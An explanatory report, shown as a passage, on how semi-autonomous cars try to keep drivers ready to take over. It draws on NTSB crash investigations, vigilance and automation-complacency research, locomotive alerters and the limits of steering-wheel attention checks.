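# Keeping drivers ready to take over in semi-autonomous cars, compared with pilots and cockpit automation

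## What is left for the driver when the car steers itself?

Partial driving automation steers and controls speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for the rest of the driving. Carmakers sell it under names such as Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (General Motors) and BlueCruise (Ford). It is not self-driving, and it relies on the driver to notice the hazards its sensors will miss and to act on them. This requires driver engagement, which means watching the road, understanding the situation and being able to act in time. A takeover is the moment when the driver resumes control, either in response to an alert from the car or after seeing trouble coming.

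Airline pilots have divided the work of flying with automation in a similar way for decades. An aircraft autopilot, usually working with an automatic throttle, holds the altitude, heading and speed that the pilots select or follows a route they have programmed. It can also land the aircraft if both the aircraft and the airport have the right equipment. It does not choose the destination, talk to air traffic control or check whether the pilots gave it a sensible target, which is one reason airlines have one pilot fly and another check.

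### Speed, distance and lane

Adaptive cruise control came first. The driver picks a speed, and the car holds it while the road is clear. Behind a slower vehicle, the car slows to keep a set following distance, then speeds up when the way is clear again, according to *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Some versions can brake to a standstill and start moving again.

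Lane centring uses a camera to detect the lane markings and makes small, continuous steering corrections to keep the car near the middle of the lane. Many cars also have lane keeping assistance, which only nudges the wheel briefly when the car drifts towards a line.

Adaptive cruise control and lane centring, used separately, each leave the driver with a continuous task. With adaptive cruise control the driver still steers, which is hard to do for long without looking at the road. With lane centring the driver still works the pedals. When both are on, the driver no longer does either task and instead supervises the car, with long stretches in which nothing needs doing and occasional moments that require immediate action.

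### Who does what at Levels 2 and 3

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (a car that drives itself anywhere a person could). Only sustained control counts towards a level. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes hazard warnings because they neither automate any of the driving nor change the driver's role. It also excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only briefly, so a car that can brake hard by itself may still be at Level 0.

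The levels that matter for driver engagement divide the work as follows.

| Task | Level 1 (driver assistance) | Level 2 (partial automation) | Level 3 (conditional automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed control | Car does one, driver does the other | Car | Car |
| Detecting hazards and responding to them | Driver | Driver | Car |
| Taking over at the system's limits | Driver | Driver | Driver, after a request |
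| Looking away from the road | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed under set conditions |

The driver's role changes only in degree between Level 1 and Level 2, but it changes greatly between Level 2 and Level 3, where the machine takes over the job of spotting hazards. SAE marked this change in 2021 by naming Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems". The standard calls the person in the seat at Level 3 a "fallback-ready user", a term that Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* mentions among the revisions. That person may look away but must be fit to drive when the request to take over comes.

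A Level 2 driver is not guaranteed a request to take over. By definition, a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to certain events, and it cannot warn the driver about a hazard it has not recognised. The driver has to notice these failures by watching the road.

The SAE levels only divide the driving between driver and car. Legal liability depends on national law, but the trade press often ties it to the levels. Computer Weekly's *Road to higher vehicle automation accelerates* describes the driver as legally responsible at Level 2 and the manufacturer as assuming liability at Level 3, which is a useful rule of thumb.

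### Hands-free and hands-required

Level 2 has two modes, hands-required and hands-free. The driver must watch the road in both, but must keep hands on the wheel only in hands-required mode. Both modes are the same level of automation because the driver has the same duty to detect hazards and respond to them.

Ford's BlueCruise shows how hands-free and hands-required modes differ in practice. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, examines the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, an electric sport utility vehicle, after two fatal crashes in early 2024. To start either mode on that car, the driver must be looking ahead and applying some force to the wheel, and the car must be centred between visible lane markings. Hands-free mode works only up to 80 mph (129 km/h)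 and only on "Blue Zone" roads, which are limited-access highways that a Ford supplier has mapped in detail. The car checks the driver's gaze with a camera on the steering column. Hands-required mode also checks for turning force on the wheel, but it is not restricted by road type and works up to 113 mph (182 km/h).

Ford allows hands-required mode on harder roads and at much higher speeds than hands-free mode. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car switches to hands-required mode and shows a different icon on the instrument panel, so the driver also has to keep track of the icon.

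### How many cars have it

The most careful US count comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers share equipment data with the federal road-safety regulator. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) covers 7.1 million vehicles of model year 2023, built by the end of July 2023 by nine manufacturers (Tesla did not take part). Of these vehicles, 68.2% had adaptive cruise control, 53.9% had lane centring, and 33.8% had a system combining the two, up from 4.9% in model year 2019.

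The NTSB concludes from the same data that more than half of new cars from these makers were capable of Level 2, because it assumes that every car with lane centring also has adaptive cruise control. That is about twenty percentage points higher than the estimate of a third. The separate shares for adaptive cruise control (68.2%) and lane centring (53.9%) do not settle the difference, since anything from 22% to 54% of cars could have both. PARTS let manufacturers decide which of their vehicles met each definition and applied no performance test, so labelling may explain part of the difference. A third is the safer figure for that model year, and a little over half is the maximum. The share rose every year from 2018, so it is probably higher now.

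More recent figures for China cover only new electric and plug-in hybrid cars. In the first four months of 2026, 87.4% of them had systems at Level 2 or above, according to ChinaEVHome's *L2+ ADAS in 87.4% of China’s New Energy Passenger Cars in Jan-April* (2026). The same article puts adaptive cruise control that works at all speeds at only 78.9%, so the 87.4% must include some cars with a more limited version, or the two numbers come from different counts. Worldwide, Computer Weekly reports an estimate by the analyst firm Berg Insight that up to eight million new cars sold in 2025 had "L2+", an industry label for the more capable Level 2 systems that is not an official SAE level. The same article describes manufacturers as struggling to get from Level 2 to Level 3, which suggests that drivers will still have to supervise these systems for some time.

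### The stopped car ahead

A supervising driver may have to catch hazards that the car is designed not to respond to. Ford designed the 2022 Mach-E's adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph (105 km/h), it would not slow down for stationary vehicles, even when the sensors had detected them. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving. The restriction therefore covers a car that broke down ten minutes earlier, but not one that brakes to a halt in front of the Mach-E, because the sensors have already registered it moving.

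This was a deliberate choice. Radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects but poor at telling one motionless object from another. An overpass, a road sign or a bridge abutment can produce a signal much like that of a parked car. The problem gets worse at long range, where a fast car has to make its decisions. If the cruise control braked for every doubtful signal, it would sometimes brake hard on an empty motorway, with other traffic close behind. Ford told the NTSB that it balances the two risks and believes its approach is consistent with the rest of the industry. If Ford's assessment is right, the gap is not limited to one model.

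Below 65 mph the restriction does not apply, though the car still slows only if its sensors identify the object as a hazard with enough confidence. Hands-free mode works up to 80 mph, so a driver could cruise at 70 mph with hands in lap, and the cruise control would not slow for a broken-down car in the same lane. At that speed the Mach-E covers about 31 metres every second and would reach a stopped car 300 metres ahead in less than ten seconds.

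Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and might still help. But it acts only when camera and radar data together give high confidence, and Ford said it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence when the car approaches a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. Mach-E drivers could also switch emergency braking off and keep using BlueCruise.

An owner could hardly have learned this from the manual, which warned that adaptive cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" but didn't mention the 65 mph restriction. According to the pages on emergency braking, that system operated up to the car's top speed for both moving and stationary vehicles ahead, though darkness and other conditions could degrade its performance. The NTSB calls this information somewhat conflicting, which understates the problem. An owner who read all of it could reasonably have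 concluded that the car would brake.

These facts concern BlueCruise version 1.0, the current software for that car at the time of the crashes. In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that Ford improve its driver monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and tighten its control of speeding in new vehicles. It did not ask Ford to remove the 65 mph restriction. From September 2029, a federal standard will require emergency braking in most new US cars to activate for stationary vehicles at speeds up to about 90 mph. Above 62 mph, however, the standard sets no minimum for how much the car must slow, so the driver will still be needed.

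### Four things called attention

Paying attention requires several things of a driver in this position. The NTSB attributes inattention to motor, visual or cognitive distraction, fatigue, impairment, or some mixture of these. The driver therefore has to meet four conditions: hands, eyes and mind must each be free of distraction, and the driver must be neither tired nor impaired.

The driver's hands must be free to take the wheel quickly. They can rest in the lap, but a driver holding a phone and a coffee would have to put something down first. The driver must watch the road and be awake and unimpaired by alcohol, drugs or exhaustion. The driver must also pay attention to what the other vehicles are doing, how the car is responding, and what it may fail to do.

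A takeover needs all four conditions. Consider the broken-down car again, at night on a quiet motorway. The main clue that it is not moving is the growth of its image on the retina as the distance shrinks, which psychologists call looming. The driver has to look ahead long enough to notice it. Light traffic makes this harder because drivers don't expect a stopped car in the middle lane of an empty road. The driver must also understand that the lights ahead belong to something stationary and that the cruise control may not respond, which a drunk or drowsy driver may not do in time. Then the driver has to use hands and feet to steer or brake.

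The four can also fail separately, so a check on one can miss a failure in another. A sensor that detects force on the steering wheel gives evidence about the driver's hands but very little about anything else. The Mach-E's camera estimates where the driver is looking, but Ford did not design it to detect drowsiness or impairment. Ford's separate drowsiness feature looks for irregularities in the driver's steering, so it doesn't work while the car is steering itself.

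Level 3 relaxes two of the conditions for a time. The driver may look away from the road and think about other things, as long as they stay awake and within reach of the controls and can return their eyes and attention to driving after a request. Level 2 relaxes none of the conditions in either mode.

The mind is the hardest of the four to observe, because a daydreaming driver can still face the windscreen with both hands on the wheel. Even drivers who detect a hazard ahead may do nothing because they expect the car to deal with it, according to a 2018 study by Victor and others that the NTSB cites.

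## Why do people stop watching a machine that usually works?

The first systematic research on fading attention concerned radar. During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay while an observer watched a radar screen for the blips that marked German submarines. The observers were well trained and had obvious reasons to care, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 chapter from the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

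### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth published his main results in 1948. In his test, a pointer about 15 cm long moved round a blank white face, one step every second. It skipped a step twelve times in twenty minutes, about once in every hundred movements, and the observer had to report each skip. Some observers watched for an hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a break between. In *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a drastic fall in performance after the first 30 minutes, with no recovery while the watch continued. A half-hour break restored performance completely.

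People become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they monitor for them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The National Academies put the loss of accuracy in Mackworth's experiments at about 10 percent after half an hour, with a slower decline after that, so his observers still caught many of the signals. Later experiments showed that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15, so a driver could experience most of it during an ordinary commute.

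Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. He told one group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals. This made no difference. Another group waited for a telephone message. They did worse overall but improved sharply when the call came and encouraged them to try harder. The call may have worked mainly as an interruption. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research that began with Mackworth's 1948 paper, *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, a noticeable interruption or feedback on performance helped his observers, but urging them to be attentive did not.

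### What fades?

Researchers still disagree about what changes in the observer's mind. Most use signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well an observer can tell a signal from the background) from criterion (how much evidence the observer wants before reporting one). Observers with a stricter criterion report fewer real signals but also raise fewer false alarms, while those who lose sensitivity confuse signals with background more often.

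In many vigilance experiments, detections and false alarms fall together, which suggests that people come to want more evidence before reporting a signal. The National Academies suggest this happens because people expect too many signals at first and become more reluctant to report one as they learn how rare signals are. People seem to become less able to tell signals from other events mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events.

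*The vigilance decrement* gives weight to a simpler possibility, that the observer stops paying attention for part of the time. Someone who daydreams for two minutes misses any real signals in that time and also raises no false alarms. In the data, this looks much like a stricter criterion for reporting a signal together with lower sensitivity, so the two explanations are hard to distinguish with the usual statistics.

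For a driver, the explanations describe different failures. A driver with a strict criterion sees the lights ahead but waits to be sure they belong to a stopped car, while a daydreaming driver has not taken in the lights.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Mackworth's observers were looking for something in the outside world. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked what happens when people have to watch a machine that has taken over their own job. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, but leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. Usually this means watching for faults and taking over when one appears.

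Automation makes taking over harder. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also needs an up-to-date mental picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from a phone may have only a few seconds to do the same. Takeovers also usually happen when something has gone wrong, so they require more skill than usual.

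On monitoring, Bainbridge relied on Mackworth. Even a highly motivated person, she wrote, cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm could do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. (Timed prompts in cars face a similar difficulty, since drivers can adapt to them.)

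Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the problem is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A Level 2 car that has not detected a stopped vehicle gives no obvious sign of failure, because it keeps steering and holding its speed as before.

Bainbridge called monitoring for rare faults "humanly impossible". That goes further than Mackworth's results, in which performance got worse but did not collapse. Her argument still holds, because even a moderate decline is enough to cause trouble if safety depends on a person catching every fault.

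### When reliability breeds complacency

Bainbridge also claimed that operators stop monitoring a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Researchers call this automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on what people have come to expect of the machine as well as how long they have been watching.

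In the classic test, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulation (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). The technical report *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) details what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults.

Each participant had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two main tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges for a pointer that drifted from its normal position. Software handled the gauge task but missed some faults. When it caught a fault, a red light came on and the software fixed the problem within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

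The gauges produced 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and the groups differed in how many the software caught:

| Condition | Faults caught by the software | Faults left for the person, per block |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 87.5% | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 56.25% | 7 |
| Variable reliability | Alternating between 56.25% and 87.5% | Alternating between 7 and 2 |

All participants were told that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed. The experiment ran for four half-hour sessions. The groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the variable-reliability group did better in all eleven later ten-minute blocks. After the fourth block, it caught more than 80% of the faults the software missed, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. The averages usually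 quoted for the experiment are 82% for variable reliability and 33% for constant reliability.

In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The constant group improved but still did not catch up with the other group, even though both had detected faults well when doing the task by hand in practice.

Most surprisingly, in the two constant groups, people whose software missed almost half of the faults were no better at catching them than people whose software missed one in eight. Within this range, steady behaviour made people worse at monitoring whether the machine was good or poor. The researchers had predicted that consistency would have an effect, on the theory that people form a fixed idea of a system early on and stop revising it when nothing changes.

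Parasuraman and colleagues also found that participants who had only the gauges to watch detected faults very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability. In this experiment, then, people became complacent only when other work competed for their attention. Drivers of partially automated cars have no steering or pedal work to distract them from watching the road, but many have a phone within reach that could.

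Experience does little to keep people watching. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Hazards in a driving simulator

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested whether the vigilance decrement also appears in a car that drives itself. Participants spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, watching for hazards the automation would not detect. By the end they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they reacted more slowly. They also rated the task demanding and stressful, although they had almost nothing to do with their hands or feet.

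A 2019 follow-up with 60 young drivers used nearly the same procedure. The car held 60 mph (97 km/h) on a straight, foggy road. Other cars stood at junctions, and about one in nineteen stuck out 38 cm into the driver's lane. Drivers had to press a steering-wheel button when they saw one of these and ignore the rest. Each car was visible for about a third of a second. The researchers took away phones and watches and did not tell the participants exactly how long the drive would last.

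The researchers also varied the difficulty. Some drivers passed a parked car every two seconds and others every four. The cars alternated between left and right for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others. Detection was worse when the cars came more often and when their side was random. With all conditions combined, detection fell from the first ten minutes to the second and then levelled off. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reported that it fell by up to 21% after 40 minutes.

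False alarms fell as well, so some of the decline may come from a stricter criterion, as in the older laboratory work. Boredom doesn't easily explain the effect of difficulty, because a busier task should have held bored drivers' attention better. The researchers concluded that sustained watching overloads people. If so, giving a driver more to monitor could make matters worse.

That conclusion should be applied cautiously outside the laboratory. The drivers in the simulator judged 15 or 30 parked cars a minute and met a dangerous one about once a minute. A motorway driver may go for months without meeting a hazard that the car misses, and may then have several seconds to see it. The experiment did not measure how often drivers miss hazards on real roads, but it does show that attention can slip within 20 minutes even without a phone to distract the driver. Greenlee drew a stronger conclusion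 in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), saying that drivers must stay alert and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening".

### What drivers do on real roads

Researchers cannot place hazards in front of people on real roads, so they film drivers and record where they look and what they do with their hands. This measures disengagement directly but gives less evidence of whether a driver would have missed a hazard.

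Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, followed ten people who each drove a Tesla Model S for a week. With Autopilot on, the drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time than when they drove by hand. Morando and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, compared drivers' glances just before and just after they took back control from Autopilot, in 290 cases. Before taking over, drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving. They did not make up for this with longer looks ahead.

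Both studies compare driving with and without automation, which leaves open whether behaviour changes as people get used to it. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan et al., 2021), an IIHS study, examined this by lending cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Ten of them had a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. After a month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Once they were used to the lane centring, they were more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off as when driving manually. A later IIHS study of Pilot Assist, also led by Reagan, covered several weeks of driving and again found more distracting activity with the system on than off.

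The month-long trial comes closest to showing complacency in ordinary driving, because drivers looked away more after gaining experience with the system. But it had only ten drivers per car, and people choose when to switch automation on. If they do so on easy roads, where they would look away more anyway, a simple comparison with manual driving exaggerates the system's effect. Road choice is a weaker explanation for the increase over the month, unless drivers also moved to easier roads during that time.

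The cars in these trials were also older models without the cameras now commonly used to check drivers' attention. Tesla, for example, began using a cabin camera to monitor Autopilot drivers in 2021. The findings apply to cars that check little beyond the steering wheel, and drivers may behave differently in newer ones.

### Drifting off and deciding to look away

A driver who opens a message has decided to stop supervising, at least for a few seconds, while a driver whose thoughts drift has made no such decision. Simulator studies that take away people's phones mostly capture drifting thoughts. On-road video mostly captures deliberate distraction, because a camera can record a hand on a phone much more easily than a daydream.

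Whether drivers look away depends partly on what they believe about their car. In the 2022 IIHS survey *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli asked owners whether they were comfortable treating their vehicle as self-driving. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said yes, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan and Infiniti's ProPILOT Assist.

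The differences may come from the technology, from advertising or from the kind of person who buys each make, and the survey data cannot separate these. Super Cruise already used a camera to check the driver's attention, but its users still trusted the system too much. Some may even have taken the close supervision as a sign that the system was capable. Drivers' reported comfort may also not match their behaviour, and the systems have changed since the survey. Tesla, for instance, added alerts to Autopilot in a December 2023 recall.

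Carmakers should counter misplaced confidence with honest names and manuals, and by having the car disable the feature for drivers who keep abusing it. These measures do little for drivers who understand the limits but whose attention drifts anyway. Mackworth's results suggest that breaks and interruptions would help those drivers, and his briefing about the danger zone is a reason to doubt that another warning in the manual would.

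One failure can lead to the other, as when a bored driver reaches for the phone. The distraction can also be quite ordinary. In the San Antonio crash of February 2024, one of the two that the NTSB investigated, the Ford driver was busy with the car's infotainment screen while BlueCruise drove at about 75 mph (120 km/h) towards a stationary Honda. The NTSB found that the driver relied too heavily on the automation. Using a built-in screen is a choice, but many drivers would hardly think of it as misuse. In the Philadelphia crash a week later, the driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone, so overreliance was only one of several likely causes.

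### Is it rational to look away?

Watching a machine takes effort, and if the machine rarely fails, that effort rarely catches a problem. By this argument, a driver who checks a reliable car less often is putting attention where it is more useful. Checking less is not a fault in itself, because complacency means checking less than the machine's reliability *warrants*.

Some evidence supports the argument. If observers become less vigilant partly because they learn how rare signals are, some of the decline is just accurate learning. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), people did visual tasks of different lengths and then saw a road scene that might contain a hazard. How long they had looked away made no difference to how often or how quickly they detected imminent hazards.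 Drivers seem to notice an obvious danger straight ahead as soon as they look up.

But the driver has to look up in time. Glaser and colleagues tested what happens after the driver's eyes return to the road, so their result doesn't apply to someone who is still reading when the hazard comes into range. At 75 mph, a car travels about 67 metres during a two-second glance.

The flight simulation also counts against a purely rational account. People whose software missed nearly half of the faults did not watch much more closely than those whose software missed one in eight, though they had much more reason to. Parasuraman and colleagues found no difference between the groups in tracking or fuel management, so the first group gained nothing there by neglecting the gauges.

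Drivers also have too little experience of rare failures to judge how likely they are, even though a long run of uneventful trips feels like proof that the car can cope. Suppose someone makes 1,000 trips, about two years of commuting, without needing to intervene. If each trip carries the same independent risk, this record rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000 trips with 95% confidence. A system that fails once in 500 trips on average would still have about a 14% chance of producing the same record, and one that fails once in 5,000 would have about an 82% chance.

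Failures also cluster in particular situations. Ford designed the 2022 Mach-E's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at motorway speeds, so a good record in moving traffic did not show how it would respond to a stationary Honda in San Antonio. Moments before that crash, the driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford avoided the Honda by quickly changing lanes. The NTSB found no braking or steering by the Ford or its driver before the impact.

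Even a driver who judged the odds correctly might not fully weigh the harm to other people. The three people who died in the BlueCruise crashes were the drivers of the stationary cars, while both Ford drivers had minor injuries.

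## Do timed prompts and hands-on-wheel checks keep a driver ready?

Railways had to deal with inattentive operators long before cars could steer themselves. A train keeps rolling if its driver collapses, so many trains have a dead-man's handle, a lever or pedal that the driver must keep pressed. Releasing it applies the brakes. This works when a driver collapses and lets go, but a dozing driver's hand or foot may stay in place. Keeping the handle pressed also doesn't show that the driver is watching the signals.

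### The locomotive alerter

The alerter replaces steady pressure with a timed prompt, which demands some input after a set interval. The US Code of Federal Regulations describes a device that monitors how the engineer (train driver) uses certain controls. If the engineer leaves them alone for too long, lights and alarms come on with growing urgency. If the engineer still doesn't move a control or press a reset button, the brakes stop the train.

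Since January 2017, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) has required alerters on locomotives that lead trains at more than 25 mph (40 km/h). Using the throttle, a brake handle, the horn or the bell can restart the alerter's timer, so an engineer who is busy driving seldom hears the alarm.

The length of the interval comes from a formula in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Alerters* section:

T = 2,400 / v

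Here T is the interval in seconds, plus or minus ten, and v is the track speed in miles per hour. At 60 mph the interval is 40 seconds, and at 30 mph it is 80, so the train travels two-thirds of a mile (about 1.1 km) in both cases. In effect, the rule limits how far a train can go without input from the engineer. Below 20 mph the interval stays between 110 and 130 seconds. Passenger railroads set their own timing, taking into account train speed and the signal system, under a separate rule reproduced by CustomsMobile.

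Resetting an alerter by pressing a button takes very little thought, and railway investigators have recognised for decades that a drowsy engineer can do it by habit without fully waking. Ordinary control movements have a similar problem. Sounding the horn at a level crossing, for example, is so routine that it is weak evidence of alertness. Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01* gave federal inspectors guidance on requiring a manual reset under the part of the rule that covers the horn.

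### How a car checks for hands

Most hands-on-wheel checks use torque sensing, which infers that hands are on the wheel from small turning forces. In a car with electric power steering, a sensor in the steering column measures how far a thin metal bar between the steering wheel and the mechanism below it twists. When the car steers itself, a motor turns the mechanism, and if nobody is holding the steering wheel, it follows and the bar twists little. A hand that pushes or resists the wheel twists the bar more.

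Software resets a timer whenever this twist reaches a threshold. If the timer reaches its limit, the car shows an attention reminder, usually a message telling the driver to hold or turn the wheel. If the driver nudges the wheel, the reminder disappears and the timer starts again. If the driver does nothing, the alerts get stronger.

A capacitive steering wheel measures touch instead. A conductive layer under the rim creates a weak electric field, and a hand on the rim changes how much charge the layer can hold. The driver doesn't have to turn the wheel, so a light grip on a straight road still counts. The timer and alerts can work as they do with torque sensing.

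All of these checks can make two kinds of mistake. They can accept an inattentive operator, and they can bother an attentive one.

| Check | What it measures | Inattentive operator it accepts | Attentive operator it bothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-man's handle | Steady pressure | One dozing with a hand or foot in place | One who shifts grip |
| Alerter | Control movements and resets | One pressing reset by habit | One with no reason to touch a control |
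| Torque sensor | Turning force on the wheel | One nudging the wheel while reading a phone | One holding the wheel lightly on a straight road |
| Capacitive wheel | Touch on the rim | One resting a hand there while daydreaming | One watching the road with hands in lap |

If the torque threshold is high, drivers who are already holding the wheel get reminders to hold it. Lowering the threshold reduces these reminders, but the sensor might then register a bump in the road as a hand. Some drivers also defeat wheel sensors deliberately.

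### Fifteen seconds at 70 mph

In hands-required mode, the 2022 Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise showed its first visual warning after 15 seconds without torque, according to the NTSB. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car would travel about 470 metres before the warning appeared. In the earlier example of a stopped car 300 metres ahead, a driver who let go of the wheel and looked down would reach it more than five seconds before the first hands-on prompt. (The Mach-E also had a camera that checked gaze in this mode.)

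A shorter interval reduces that distance but produces more prompts. The figures in the table are for a driver who touches the wheel only when prompted, and they don't account for response time.

| Interval before first prompt | Distance at 70 mph | Prompts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 160 m | 720 |
| 15 seconds | 470 m | 240 |
| 1 minute | 1.9 km | 60 |
| 2 minutes | 3.8 km | 30 |
| 5 minutes | 9.4 km | 12 |

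Drivers would find prompts unbearable if they came often enough to protect them from hitting a stopped car. At five-second intervals, a driver with hands in lap would get a prompt every 160 metres, nearly always when nothing was wrong. People learn to answer such prompts quickly and without thinking, and the same habit weakens the alerter. Mackworth's observers did improve after a single interruption, a telephone call, so an occasional prompt may well refresh a driver's attention, but one that comes every few seconds soon becomes routine.

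The larger problem is that answering a prompt is weak evidence of attention. As an illustration, suppose drivers are attentive 70% of the time, and answer 99% of prompts when attentive and 97% when distracted. An answered prompt then raises the probability that the driver is attentive from 70% to only 70.4%. A missed prompt is stronger evidence, raising the probability of distraction from 30% to 56%. An answer reveals little whenever distracted drivers respond nearly as reliably as attentive ones. Timed prompts are therefore much better at detecting a driver who has collapsed or fallen deeply asleep than one who is reading messages.

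Ford's data for part of the San Antonio driver's trip show that his Mach-E twice prompted him to put his hands on the wheel, both times as BlueCruise changed from hands-free to hands-required mode. The NTSB found that the car detected torque within two seconds each time. The recording ended about five and a half minutes before he hit the stationary Honda while using the car's screen in hands-free mode. His quick responses showed that he could reach the wheel, but not that he would keep watching the road.

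### Williston, 2016

Tesla's early Autopilot is an example of a system with a long interval between prompts. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned left across its path. Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the car went under the trailer, killing the driver. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had enough time to prevent the crash, and the police cited the lorry driver for failing to give way.

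The Tesla measured torque on the steering wheel. Above 45 mph (72 km/h), it gave its first visual warning after one to five minutes without torque, depending on conditions such as whether the car was following another vehicle. At 45 mph or below, it gave a hands-off warning only if the car went round a sharp enough bend.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. The car detected torque on the steering wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time Autopilot was on. It also showed seven visual warnings, six of which went on to a first chime. None reached the second, louder chime. The equal number of warnings and torque detections suggests that the driver mostly touched the wheel after a warning and then let go again, which satisfied the system each time.

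A low torque count does not prove that a driver is looking away, because a driver can watch the road with both hands in their lap. Investigators found no evidence that the driver was using a phone or computer at the time, although his phone and one laptop were too damaged to give conclusive results. His failure to react to a lorry in plain view is the strongest evidence that he was not paying attention.

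The driver's last input was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. Changing the speed reset the hands-off timer, although it did not require a hand on the steering wheel's rim. A 15-second timer would have prompted him about seven times in those 111 seconds. One of those prompts might have made him look up, but he could also have nudged the wheel without looking up.

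Tesla shortened the interval in a software update that September. Above 45 mph, the first warning now came after three minutes behind another vehicle or two minutes on an open road. After three warnings, Autopilot's steering became unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. But if changing the cruise speed still reset the timer, the two-minute warning would have come nine seconds after the Williston crash.

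The NTSB called steering torque "a poor surrogate means" of judging a driver's engagement, because driving is mainly a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It asked six carmakers to develop a better method.

### Mountain View, 2018

A crash in California on 23 March 2018 gave clearer evidence of distraction. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot was approaching a motorway junction in Mountain View when it steered left out of its lane, into the paved triangle between the main road and an exit. It sped up and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h), and the driver died.

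According to the NTSB, the driver was probably playing a game on his phone and did not notice the car leaving its lane. The board found that Autopilot had no effective way to monitor his engagement and that its alerts came too late to make him respond. It again rejected steering torque as a measure of engagement and rated as unacceptable Tesla's response to its earlier request for a better method.

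Shortening the interval between prompts would only partly help in a case like this. Autopilot's steering error took seconds to develop, so a prompt would have had to come within those seconds, and the driver would have had to look at the road as well as touch the wheel. A torque sensor can detect a hand on the wheel, but it can't detect that the driver is holding a phone in the other.

### How drivers adapt to reminders

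Crash investigations cover drivers for whom the checks failed. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues studied how ordinary drivers respond in *Finding windows of opportunity* (2025). The 14 participants, 12 of them men, had an average age of 39 and had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. The cars had cabin cameras, but Autopilot did not yet use them to monitor the driver. It relied on input at the steering wheel, where pressing certain controls also counted as a response.

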